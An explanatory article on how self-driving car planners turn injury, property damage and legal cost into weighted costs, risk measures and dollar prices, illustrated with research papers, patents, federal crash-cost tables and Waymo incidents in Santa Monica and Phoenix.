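# How self-driving cars trade off injury, property damage and legal cost

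## What does a self-driving car weigh when it chooses a manoeuvre?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. Most cars that carry passengers today with nobody at the wheel are robotaxis, which drive themselves only inside a defined service area. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had covered more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

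Many times a second, a self-driving car's planning software, or planner, generates possible trajectories and selects one. A trajectory is a path plus the car's speed at each point along it. Every trajectory carries some chance of injuring people, damaging property and incurring legal costs, meaning fines, defence costs, punitive damages and regulatory sanctions (compensation for injuries and repairs is counted separately). Lowering one of these risks can raise another. For example, braking hard for a shape that may be a child makes the car less likely to hit a child but more likely to be hit from behind.

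### One planning cycle

In each cycle, the car first estimates what is around it. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a learned model combines the sensors' readings to work out what objects are nearby and where they are. For example, the software might estimate a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road and a 98 per cent chance that the blind spot is clear (Goodall, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, 2016).

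The software then predicts several paths that each nearby road user might take over the next few seconds. These paths depend on the type of road user, because a cyclist can move in ways that a lorry cannot.

The planner then needs candidate trajectories. In *CLOVER* (2026), a research system, a neural network proposes a batch of them, each covering four seconds in half-second steps. Each candidate is therefore a list of eight future positions, with a heading at each. Other systems take their candidates from a fixed library. Either way, the planner can only choose from the candidates it has. If none of them slows down early, it cannot select that manoeuvre, however well it would have scored.

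The planner ends each cycle by scoring the candidate trajectories and selecting one. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) has the simplest version, in which a scorer gives each candidate a number and the car follows the one with the highest. (Some engineers minimise a cost instead, which is the same operation with the sign reversed.) *CoPlanner* (2025) first checks the opening stretch of each group of candidates, and if none passes, the car brakes hard for that cycle. Otherwise, the planner scores the remaining candidates over eight seconds in each of several predicted futures and averages each candidate's scores. The car then drives the first part of the chosen trajectory before a new cycle begins with fresh sensor readings.

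*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the textbook design, which keeps these steps in separate modules. The prediction module passes the likely paths of other road users to the planner, which searches for the trajectory of minimum cost. End-to-end designs train one network to go from sensor data to a trajectory. Waymo's design is somewhere between the two. A large learned model proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic law and intervenes if the proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither of Waymo's two posts gives the numbers used in those checks, so the worked examples below come from researchers and a patent.

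### Cost terms, weights, constraints and thresholds

A cost term measures how bad a trajectory is in one respect. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has four cost terms, which cover the length of the path, its smoothness, its clearance from obstacles, and whether it enters areas that traffic rules prohibit. Clearance is an indirect measure of injury and property damage, and the traffic-rule term is a rough, indirect measure of legal cost. Such indirect measures take little computation. Gerdes and Thornton, in *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), consider a cost that directly estimates property damage, injury or death for each road user, and point out how much the car would have to know about the objects around it. The next section covers how engineers make such estimates.

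A weight is the factor by which the planner multiplies a cost term before adding the terms up:

total cost = (weight × injury) + (weight × damage) + (weight × legal cost)

The weights a planner gives to injury and damage set the rate at which it trades one for the other. If injury has a weight of 10 and damage a weight of 1, the planner will accept up to ten extra units of damage to avoid one unit of injury. People tend to overlook that it will also accept one extra unit of injury to avoid more than ten units of damage.

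Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would let it see the light, at some risk. The patent assigns each bad event a magnitude and multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so its penalty is 1. Being hit from behind has a magnitude of only 10,000, but its probability is 0.03 per cent, so its penalty is 3. With the other two collision risks, the total for crashes is 6.5. Interference with a right turn has a magnitude of only 50, but it is certain to happen if the car is planning to turn right, so its penalty is 50, more than seven times the total for crashes. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may not have been used in a real car. They do show how a small, certain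 inconvenience can outweigh a grave but unlikely harm when both are put on one scale.

A threshold, unlike a weight, sets the highest value of a cost or risk that counts as acceptable, and reductions below it don't improve a trajectory's score. Suppose two trajectories have injury risks of 4 and 1, in whatever unit, and the threshold is 5. The planner penalises only the excess, the amount above the threshold, which is zero for both. If the planner handles injury only through the threshold, the difference in risk doesn't affect its choice, and it may pick the riskier trajectory because it is a second quicker. With a weight instead, the three units of difference would always count in the comparison.

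A constraint is a requirement that a trajectory must meet to be considered. Thresholds often serve as constraints, ruling out any trajectory that exceeds them. *PIE* (2025) describes a common research benchmark that has both constraints and thresholds. A trajectory that ends in a collision or leaves the drivable area scores zero, no matter how well it does otherwise, and the comfort part of the score compares acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) with set thresholds. Real planners mix weights, thresholds and constraints.

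### Who bears which cost

A manoeuvre can injure people inside or outside the car. It can also damage vehicles and other property, at a cost to the owners and their insurers. The company that made or operates the system bears most of any legal cost.

Property damage is the most common of these outcomes. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and more than 80 per cent of them caused no apparent injury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The Waymo was stationary in 82 of the crashes. Although injuries are less common, a single serious one can outweigh many cases of minor damage.

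A company can face legal costs without a crash if its cars put other people in danger. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass school buses that had their red lights flashing, which endangered schoolchildren. The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations.

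When a self-driving car weighs one cost against another, it usually also weighs one group of people against another. This is true even when it considers only one kind of cost. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, describe a self-driving car between a cyclist and a truck. Moving towards the cyclist puts more of the risk on the cyclist, and moving towards the truck puts more of it on the car's own passengers. They cite survey evidence that people approve of cars that minimise total harm but would rather ride in one that protects them, and they conclude that manufacturers have a commercial reason to make cars steer closer to the cyclist. Goodall describes a similar case with a truck on one side and a small car on the other. A planner that minimises total harm moves slightly away from the truck, and over millions of miles drivers of small cars have slightly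 more crashes as a result, though nobody asked them to accept the added risk.

### One number for many possible outcomes

The cost of a trajectory, treated as known so far, is uncertain because the pedestrian may step out or stay where she is. The planner therefore needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a range of possible outcomes into one number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, suggest imagining an agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate, to cover whatever costs the robot causes. The risk measure is the agency's rule for setting the deposit.

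Suppose a trajectory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a cost of 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The average cost is 0.1 and the worst case is 100. Value at risk at the 99 per cent level is the lowest figure that the cost exceeds no more than 1 per cent of the time. Here it is 0, because the collision happens only 0.1 per cent of the time. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in a stated worst share of outcomes. If that share is 1 per cent, it covers the ten worst of 1,000 runs. One of those costs 100 and nine cost nothing, so CVaR is 10.

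In an invented alternative, the car moves over, which avoids the collision but brings a 5 in 100 chance of clipping a wing mirror, at a cost of 4.

| Risk measure | Keep course | Move over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 | Keep course |
| Worst case | 100 | 4 | Move over |
| Value at risk, 99 per cent | 0 | 4 | Keep course |
| CVaR, 99 per cent | 10 | 4 | Move over |

The facts are the same in every row, but keeping course comes out better on two of the measures and moving over comes out better on the other two. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same effect in a fuller example and concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure. One of its settings caps the probability of collision at 0.001, a limit that "keep course" would narrowly meet.

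The average can hide a rare disaster behind many uneventful trips, and Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be content to hear that the car, on average, does not crash. Planning for the worst case is too cautious, because a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage". Value at risk ignores how severe the worst outcomes are. If the collision in the example cost 10,000 instead of 100, value at risk would still be 0, while CVaR would rise to 1,000. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adopts CVaR for this reason, and bank regulators switched from value at risk to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

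A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk, but this can be badly wrong when many outcomes have the same cost. In the example, the value at risk is 0 and every run has a cost of at least 0, so the shortcut averages all the runs and gives 0.1. No risk measure can account for events that the prediction step leaves out. If a planner samples 20 possible futures, there is a 98% chance that none of them includes a 1 in 1,000 event.

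Planners combine their predicted futures in different ways. *CoPlanner* takes the average over them. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) starts from the average and subtracts two penalties, one for how far the worst outcomes fall below the average and one for how much the result varies between futures. Somebody has to choose the weight of each penalty.

### Passing a parked van

A self-driving car chooses among many possible trajectories and can only estimate the probability of each outcome. Early writing on the ethics of self-driving cars instead used the trolley problem, a thought experiment with two options that both lead to certain death. Goodall, and later Geisslinger and colleagues, argued for treating the choice as risk management. This approach also covers lane position and following distance in ordinary driving, where a slight imbalance in risk leads to crashes over enough miles.

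When a van is parked at the kerb on a street with a 25 mph limit, someone may step out from behind it even if nobody is in sight. Geisslinger and colleagues give trajectories close to such hidden areas a slightly higher collision probability, and note that this alone may be reason to change speed. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph over 100 feet adds less than two seconds to the trip and cuts the car's kinetic energy, which they take as a fair guide to the severity of injury, by 64 per cent. But if the driver behind is following too closely, slowing may lead to a rear-end collision. The car could instead keep its speed and swing wide, but then it may cross the centre line, which risks a collision with oncoming traffic and a traffic citation for its operator. The choice therefore involves possible injury, damage and legal cost, although most likely none of them will occur.

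On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with no one inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. She reported minor injuries.

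Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right, the emergency braking was good. However, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in the seconds before the child appeared, given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

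A rough calculation suggests how much those seconds mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would, over the same distance, stop one travelling at just under 16 mph. This assumes equally hard braking and ignores the child's own movement, and neither agency has made such a finding. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not show whether a lower starting speed would have helped, because it appears to take the 17 mph as given.

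## How are injury, damage and legal cost turned into numbers?

Waymo says its car hit a child at 6 mph in the Santa Monica crash, and estimates that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The slower impact is less harmful, but engineers need to quantify the difference because the car's planner may have to weigh it against a rear-end collision or a traffic fine. They therefore estimate the expected injury from the impact speed, then express injuries, repairs and penalties in a common unit, often dollars.

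### From impact speed to injury

Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 to 6. *Employing Severity of Injury to Contextualize Complex Risk Mitigation Scenarios* (Serafim Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues, 2020) lists an example injury and a rough chance of death for each grade.

| AIS grade | Example | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | Superficial cut | 0 |
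| 2 Moderate | Fractured breastbone | 1–2% |
| 3 Serious | Open fracture of the upper arm | 8–10% |
| 4 Severe | Perforated windpipe | 5–50% |
| 5 Critical | Ruptured liver with tissue loss | 5–50% |
| 6 Maximum | Severed aorta | 100% |

A person's overall grade, known as MAIS, is the grade of their worst single injury. MAIS3+ means at least one injury of grade 3 or above. The grades reflect the immediate threat to life, so they are a weaker guide to long-term harm. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a 2023 report for NHTSA, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues point out that some low-grade leg injuries have serious and expensive long-term effects. A planner that counts only MAIS3+ injuries ignores these.

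An injury risk function gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity at each impact speed. Researchers often use the logistic form:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·v))

Here v is the impact speed, b sets how steeply the risk rises with speed, and a shifts the curve towards lower or higher speeds. The curve is S-shaped and lies between 0 and 1. Researchers fit a and b to crash records, with separate values for each severity and each type of collision.

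*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reproduces figures that Cuerden, Richards and Hill collected from 108 British crashes involving pedestrians. The share of pedestrians killed was 4 per cent at impact speeds of 30–40 km/h, 13 per cent at 40–50, 11 per cent at 50–60 and 50 per cent above 60 km/h. A logistic curve through the 30–40 and 50–60 figures, each placed at the middle of its band, has a = −5.08 and b = 0.0544. On this curve, a + b·v is −3.45 at 30 km/h and the risk of death is 3 per cent. At 50 km/h, a + b·v is −2.36 and the risk is 9 per cent, nearly three times as high.

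A curve through the figures for 30–40 and 40–50 km/h gives a risk of 22 per cent at 50 km/h. A proper fit would use every record, but 108 crashes are too few to give a reliable curve, and the recorded death rate even falls slightly between 40–50 and 50–60 km/h. Serafim Guardini and colleagues warn that applying the same method to a different database may produce a different curve.

Crash records also miss many people who are unhurt or have less serious injuries. The British figures divide pedestrians into slightly injured, severely injured and killed, with no category for those who were unhurt. In the United States, according to Blincoe and colleagues, about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and these tend to involve only minor or moderate injuries. A curve fitted to such records will overstate the danger of a given impact.

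In the British figures, all injuries at up to 10 km/h (about 6 mph) were slight, while a third of those at 20–30 km/h, which includes 14 mph, were severe. If Waymo's two speeds are right, the difference between them matters a good deal. The figures don't separate children from adults, though, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to a nine-year-old. Pickering and Burnham list the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle among the main influences on injury, but hold both fixed to keep the model simple.

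Other models use more features of the crash. Wu (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Cost-Prediction-Based Decision-Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions Using Ethical Foundations*, trained one on Canadian crash records from 1999 to 2017 to predict an injury level for each person involved. Wu cautions against judging such models by overall accuracy, because some injury levels are far more common than others and a model can score well by always predicting the most common one. The thesis assumes that vehicles share information about their occupants by radio. Without that information, a planner would have to estimate how many people are in the car ahead.

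### One scale for pedestrians and passengers

A planner may have to compare hitting a pedestrian with hitting a wall, which endangers the car's passengers. Pickering and Burnham rate both harms on one five-level scale, using impact speed for pedestrians and how far the front of the car crushes for passengers. They use crush only as a proxy for injury and don't count the repair cost.

| Pedestrian impact speed | Crush of the car's front | Cost per person |
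|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.27 m | 1 |
| 25 mph | 0.42 m | 4 |
| 35 mph | 0.58 m | 36 |
| 45 mph | 0.73 m | 576 |
| 55 mph | 0.89 m | 14,400 |

The costs are squared factorials, so the last one is (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5)². Pickering and Burnham chose this rule to give severe collisions very high costs, and did not derive it from injury data. Values between two levels are set in proportion, and the total is multiplied by the number of people.

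In their worked example, a car with two occupants is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), 10 metres from a collision. It can hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. Braking brings it down to 17.3 metres per second. The model treats the front of the car as a spring:

crush = impact speed × √(mass / stiffness)

A mass of 1,407 kg and a stiffness of 894,300 newtons per metre give a crush of 0.69 metres. Both outcomes fall between the third and fourth levels. The pedestrians' impact speed is 37 per cent of the way up, which gives 238 each and 476 for the pair. The crush is 71 per cent of the way up, which gives 417 per occupant and 834 for the pair. The pedestrians' total is lower, so the car should steer into them.

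The paper reaches the opposite result because it puts the occupants' total at 390, which gives the barrier the lower total. The formula gives 390 only if the 71 per cent and the remaining 29 per cent are swapped, so this looks like an arithmetic error. With the corrected total, the car would swerve into two pedestrians to spare two passengers behind a crumple zone. Few people would want that, so the scale itself also seems to need re-examining.

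The scale's third level treats a pedestrian hit at 35 mph as equal to a passenger in a car whose front has crushed by 0.58 metres. The paper classes crush below 0.59 metres as low risk because the passenger compartment is still intact. Yet in the British figures, every pedestrian hit at around 35 mph was severely injured or killed. The scale is also of little use at low speeds. Both of Waymo's figures for Santa Monica lie below its lowest level.

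### Whose harm counts

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, Gerdes and Thornton call occupant safety "the dominant paradigm in vehicle design", with a few exceptions such as attention to pedestrian collisions. Serafim Guardini and colleagues found that earlier planners for unavoidable crashes had the same bias and counted only injuries to the car's occupants.

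Their own method covers everyone. It looks up the injury curves for each type of object, multiplies the probabilities of death, severe injury and slight injury by weights, and adds the results. It then multiplies the sum by the probability that the object is really there. The method leaves manufacturers and governments to choose the weights, which can favour either pedestrians and cyclists or the car's occupants.

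The last step rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled scores show which object in view would be worst to hit, but not how bad the collision would be. An object that is alone in view counts as the most critical, whatever it is. A regulator setting a threshold for injury risk would need the figures from before this step.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues tested three ways of counting risk by running a planner through 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. The "egoistic" version counted only the risk to the car, the "altruistic" version counted only the risk to other road users, and the "collective" version averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3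 per cent. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put much more risk on the car without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did.

These percentages measure changes in estimated risk, not in injuries. Risk in the experiment depends partly on how well other road users can predict what the car will do, so a car can lower it by not cutting in from someone's blind spot, even if cutting in would not have caused a collision. The researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand, and the simulated road users did not react to the car. Still, the result shows that a planner can lower its own risk by increasing the risk to others, even if nobody designed it to do so. A planner that measures only its own risk cannot detect this.

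### Estimating damage

The simplest estimates start from the type of object. *Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Collision Severity* (Wang and Gerdts, 2024) gives each type a constant and multiplies it by the relative speed and by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as distance from the object increases. The constants are 10 for a building or bus station, 20 for a car, 30 for a bus, and either 40 or 200 for a pedestrian. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, hitting a car scores 200 and hitting a pedestrian scores 400 or 2,000.

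The value assigned to a pedestrian can change the car's path. In one simulation, Wang and Gerdts placed two pedestrians on one side of the road and four on the other. When they raised the value for one of the two, a small child, from 40 to 200, the car went round the child on the opposite side. They say there are no exact rules for setting these values and that an expert commission should set them.

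A single constant also mixes injury with property damage. A bus may score more than a car because it carries more people or because it costs more to repair, and you can't tell which from the number 30. This makes it impossible to set separate thresholds for injury and property damage.

This formula leaves out mass, which affects how much energy goes into bending metal. A 1,400 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second has 70 kilojoules of kinetic energy. If it hits a rigid wall and stops, nearly all of that goes into crushing the car. If it hits a parked car of the same mass and the two move off together, half the energy remains as motion and the other 35 kilojoules go into damaging both cars. Doubling the speed would quadruple these energies but only double Wang and Gerdts's score. Serafim Guardini and colleagues describe another method that uses the ratio of the two masses, together with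 relative speed and the angle of the collision. Cameras and lidar can't measure mass, so a planner has to estimate it from a vehicle's size and type.

A planner still has to convert crash energy into a repair cost. According to Blincoe and colleagues, property damage averaged $3,200 per damaged vehicle in crashes where nobody was hurt. They attribute part of the rise in repair costs since 2010 to more expensive vehicles and to safety equipment, such as air bags, that must be replaced after a crash. The same dent can therefore cost very different amounts to repair on different vehicles, and a planner that uses only an object's type will miss most of that difference.

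### The pole in Phoenix

A mistaken damage estimate can cause a crash. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car had some damage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), submitted to NHTSA on 10 June, covers 672 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. It says that a collision could occur if four conditions were all true:

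1. A pole or similar permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The car's perception system gave the object "a low damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example when pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

As a remedy, Waymo updated the software in every affected car between 29 May and 3 June to improve the response to poles and similar objects. It also corrected its maps by adding hard road edges near such objects, and all the cars were using the new map by 6 June. Waymo owned the whole fleet, so it had no outside owners to notify. On 5 June, after the software update was complete, its Safety Board decided that the problem warranted a report to NHTSA.

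The report lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". It doesn't explain why a utility pole received a low score, what scale the score used, whether "damage" meant damage to the car, the object or people, or how the planner used the score. Such a score is useful because a car shouldn't brake hard for a plastic bag. But the low score could have acted as a small weight, so that the planner ranked hitting the pole above a clumsier way of pulling over. Or it could have fallen below a threshold, so that the planner ignored the pole.

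Both explanations fit the four conditions, but they require different fixes. If the weight was too small, Waymo would need to raise it. If a threshold made the car ignore the pole, Waymo would need to change the threshold or correct the score. Otherwise, the car might ignore other solid objects too. The report says only that the new software improved the response to poles. The map correction compensates for a bad score only where someone has drawn the road edge on the map.

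### Estimating legal cost

For a given crash or traffic violation, legal cost can be built up from two factors:

expected legal cost = probability of being held responsible × expected sanction

The planner would then multiply this by the probability that the event happens. Defence costs need a separate allowance, because a company pays its lawyers even when it wins.

Both factors are poorly known. The probability of being held responsible depends on the local law and on evidence that investigators collect afterwards, and there are still few court judgments about cars with nobody at the wheel. The sanction could be anything from a traffic fine to punitive damages or a suspended permit. Suppose the probability is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent and the sanction between $100,000 and $5 million. The expected cost is then anywhere from $1,000 to $500,000, which is too wide a range to tell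 the planner much. (These figures are invented, but the real ones are unlikely to be much tighter.)

Sanctions for repeated violations can also exceed the sum of the penalties for each one. Passing one stopped school bus might bring a modest fine, while a pattern of such violations can bring a recall and a federal investigation, as it did for Waymo. A planner that assigns a legal cost to each pass separately will leave out the largest part of that cost.

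### Official prices for crashes

Blincoe and colleagues give average costs by severity and list property damage and legal costs separately. Federal practice is still based on these costs. The *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) from FMCSA, the agency that oversees truck and bus safety, follows the same method. The table gives the main figures in 2019 dollars, per damaged vehicle in the first row and per injured person in the others.

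| Severity | Property damage | Legal costs | All economic costs | Including lost quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle damaged, nobody hurt | $3,200 | $0 | $5,251 | $5,251 |
| MAIS1 | $9,650 | $740 | $19,344 | $60,456 |
| MAIS2 | $9,616 | $6,243 | $71,419 | $473,760 |
| MAIS3 | $17,835 | $27,714 | $280,726 | $2,044,607 |
| MAIS4 | $20,565 | $73,799 | $675,727 | $3,613,735 |
| MAIS5 | $23,234 | $110,012 | $979,328 | $6,048,251 |
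| Death | $15,185 | $138,025 | $1,606,644 | $11,258,495 |

Economic costs include medical care, lost work and congestion, as well as the two costs listed separately. These prices let a planner compare different kinds of risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a MAIS3 injury has an expected cost of about $204, and a 1 in 100 chance of damaging one vehicle has an expected cost of about $53.

The weight a planner gives to a death depends heavily on which of the last two columns it uses. One death equals about 300 damaged vehicles if the planner counts only economic costs, and about 2,100 if it also counts lost quality of life. Choosing the economic column because its figures are firmer therefore cuts the weight of a death, relative to vehicle damage, to about a seventh.

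The legal column is a poor guide to what a robotaxi company would pay. It averages US crashes from 2019, when almost every car had a human driver. It also puts the legal cost at zero when nobody is hurt, so it leaves out cases like the school-bus recall. The other columns are averages too, and Blincoe and colleagues say individual cases can cost three or more times the average.

Most of the dollar value assigned to a death comes from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official value for analyses with a base year of 2025,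 in a table that took effect in its present form in March 2026. The value for 2019 was $10.9 million, so an engineer who combines the new value with the 2019 repair costs will overstate the cost of injury relative to damage.

The value is also uncertain. Blincoe and colleagues report published estimates from a few million dollars to more than $30 million. When they lower and raise the official value by 40 per cent, as the department recommends, their estimate of the total harm from US crashes in 2019 ranges from $869 billion to $1.76 trillion. If changing the value within that range changes a planner's choice, the figures aren't precise enough to justify that choice.

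### Counting the same harm twice

The compensation a company pays through the courts covers injuries and repairs that the planner has already counted, so adding the full legal cost to the costs of injury and damage counts the same harm twice.

Crashes A and B are invented examples. In crash A, the company is responsible. The injuries come to $100,000 and the repairs to $10,000. The company pays $110,000 in compensation for them, and its legal cost is $20,000. In crash B, another driver is responsible. The injuries come to $140,000 and the repairs to $10,000, and the company pays nothing.

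| | Crash A | Crash B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury + damage + legal cost | $130,000 | $150,000 |
| The same, with compensation added | $240,000 | $150,000 |

Crash A is less bad when both crashes are counted correctly. Once compensation is added, crash B looks much better, even though people in it are hurt more. This error makes only the crashes that the company has to pay for look worse, so it pushes the planner towards crashes that are someone else's fault.

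The remedy is to keep compensation out of the legal term. Whether fines belong in it depends on whose costs are being counted. A fine only moves money from the company to the state, so it is a cost to the company but not to society as a whole. Defence costs are a cost to both, because the company pays for lawyers' time that could have been used elsewhere.

The injury figures have a similar overlap. The amount people will pay to avoid death presumably reflects, in part, the earnings they would lose, which the NHTSA figures also list separately. This is probably why NHTSA puts the lost quality of life from a death at $9.65 million rather than $10.9 million, the full official value of a statistical life. Adding the full value to the economic costs would count lost earnings twice.

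A company could also avoid double counting by dropping injury and damage and counting only what it expects to pay. The sums would then be consistent, but the company would count the cost of crash B as zero. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that crash victims themselves bear about 23 per cent of the economic costs of crashes, and none of that would appear in the company's accounts.

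## How are the numbers combined into one decision?

Once a planner has injury, damage and legal cost in dollars, it can add them up and drive the trajectory with the lowest total:

total = (probability of serious injury × price of a serious injury) + damage + legal cost

The total for each option is a weighted sum of injury, property damage and legal cost. The weight on injury is the dollar price of an injury, and the other two have a weight of 1 because they are already in dollars. Only the ratios between the weights affect the decision, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

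In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the road and the car can still make one of three manoeuvres. Property damage and legal cost are expected values, and the legal cost excludes compensation.

| Manoeuvre | Probability of serious injury | Damage | Legal cost | Total at $1,000,000 per injury | Total at $200,000 per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2.0% | $500 | $1,000 | $21,500 | $5,500 |
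| Steer into a parked car | 0.1% | $9,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 | $13,200 |
| Cross the centre line | 0.4% | $300 | $12,000 | $16,300 | $13,100 |

The car steers into the parked car if a MAIS3 injury is priced at $1,000,000, and brakes if it is priced at $200,000. The choice changes near $605,000, where the two manoeuvres have the same total cost. NHTSA's price for a MAIS3 injury is below $605,000 if it covers only economic costs, so the car would brake, and above it if it includes lost quality of life, so the car would steer into the parked car.

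The estimated probabilities matter just as much. At $1,000,000, braking would be the better choice if its injury risk were 1.2 per cent instead of 2.0. The two curves fitted to the British crash records differed by more than that at 50 km/h, so an error of this size is quite possible.

A real planner also has to weigh delay. Goodall cites official 2015 US values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time. At those values, a minute is worth 22 cents, so a planner would accept an extra 1 in 42 million chance of killing someone to save one passenger a minute. The same tradeoff applies on every trip, so the risk accumulates even if it may seem tolerable for one.

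Goodall is wary of using the value of a statistical life when death is fairly certain. Most people don't consult it before rescuing trapped miners, and he suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A plain weighted sum can't do this, because it treats a 1 per cent chance of death for each of 100 people as equal to the certain death of one.

### A compromise that no price selects

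Crossing the centre line looks like a reasonable compromise. It is much less likely than braking to injure anyone, and its damage and legal costs total $12,300, slightly less than the $13,000 for hitting the parked car. Economists would call it efficient, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one.

Yet it is not the best option at any price of injury, because it beats braking only if the price is above $675,000 and beats the parked car only if the price is below about $233,000.

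Crossing the centre line never has the lowest total cost, whatever price is put on injury, because a mixture of braking and hitting the parked car would cost less. Suppose the car braked in 3 out of every 19 such emergencies and hit the parked car in the other 16. The average injury risk would be 0.4 per cent, the same as for crossing the line, but the average bill would be $11,184 instead of $12,300. The mixture's average total lies between the totals for braking and for hitting the parked car, so one of those two must cost no more than the mixture, and therefore less than crossing the line.

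With separate weights for damage and legal cost, this option can have the lowest total, because it does the least damage of the three. If injury is set at $1,000,000, that happens once the planner counts each dollar of damage as more than about $1.26. Other compromises never have the lowest total, whatever the weights. Suppose the car could also brake while brushing the side of the parked car, with an injury risk of 0.4 per cent, damage of $8,000 and a legal cost of $3,800. None of the other three manoeuvres beats it on every cost, so it is efficient. But the same 3-in-19 mixture has an injury risk of 0.4 per cent, damage of $7,658 and a legal cost of $3,526. By the argument about averages, either braking or hitting the parked car squarely therefore has a lower total under any set of weights.

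A different formula could select brushing the parked car. For example, the planner could divide each cost by the highest figure in its column, then choose the manoeuvre whose largest result is lowest. Each of the original manoeuvres is the worst in one column and so scores 1, while brushing the parked car scores 0.89. However, this rule ignores all but the largest of a manoeuvre's scaled costs. Thresholds can also select such compromises, as long as some trajectory meets them all.

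This limit of weighted sums matters most when the available trajectories fall into separate groups. A car can pass a fallen branch on the left or right but not through the middle, so a small change in one weight can switch the car's path from one side to the other.

### Two patent documents

Patents are among the few places where companies have published numbers or ranking rules for these trade-offs, although a patent doesn't show what a company's cars actually run. In the Google patent's example, a car is behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move to the left lane for a better view. Knowing the light's colour is given a value of 100, and moving over raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, so the gain is 30. The car then subtracts the penalties for moving, which add up to 8 if it is going straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right. This gives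 a score of 22 for going straight on and −28 for turning. If the car needs a score of at least 10, it moves over only when it is going straight on.

The magnitudes also imply rates of exchange. Hitting a pedestrian has 2,000 times the magnitude of losing the planned turn, so this car would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to keep its turn. Few engineers would agree to that rate if asked directly. Working out such rates is an easy way to check any set of weights.

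In August 2022, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, received a later patent from the same inventors, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). Its method again weighs expected information gains against risk costs.

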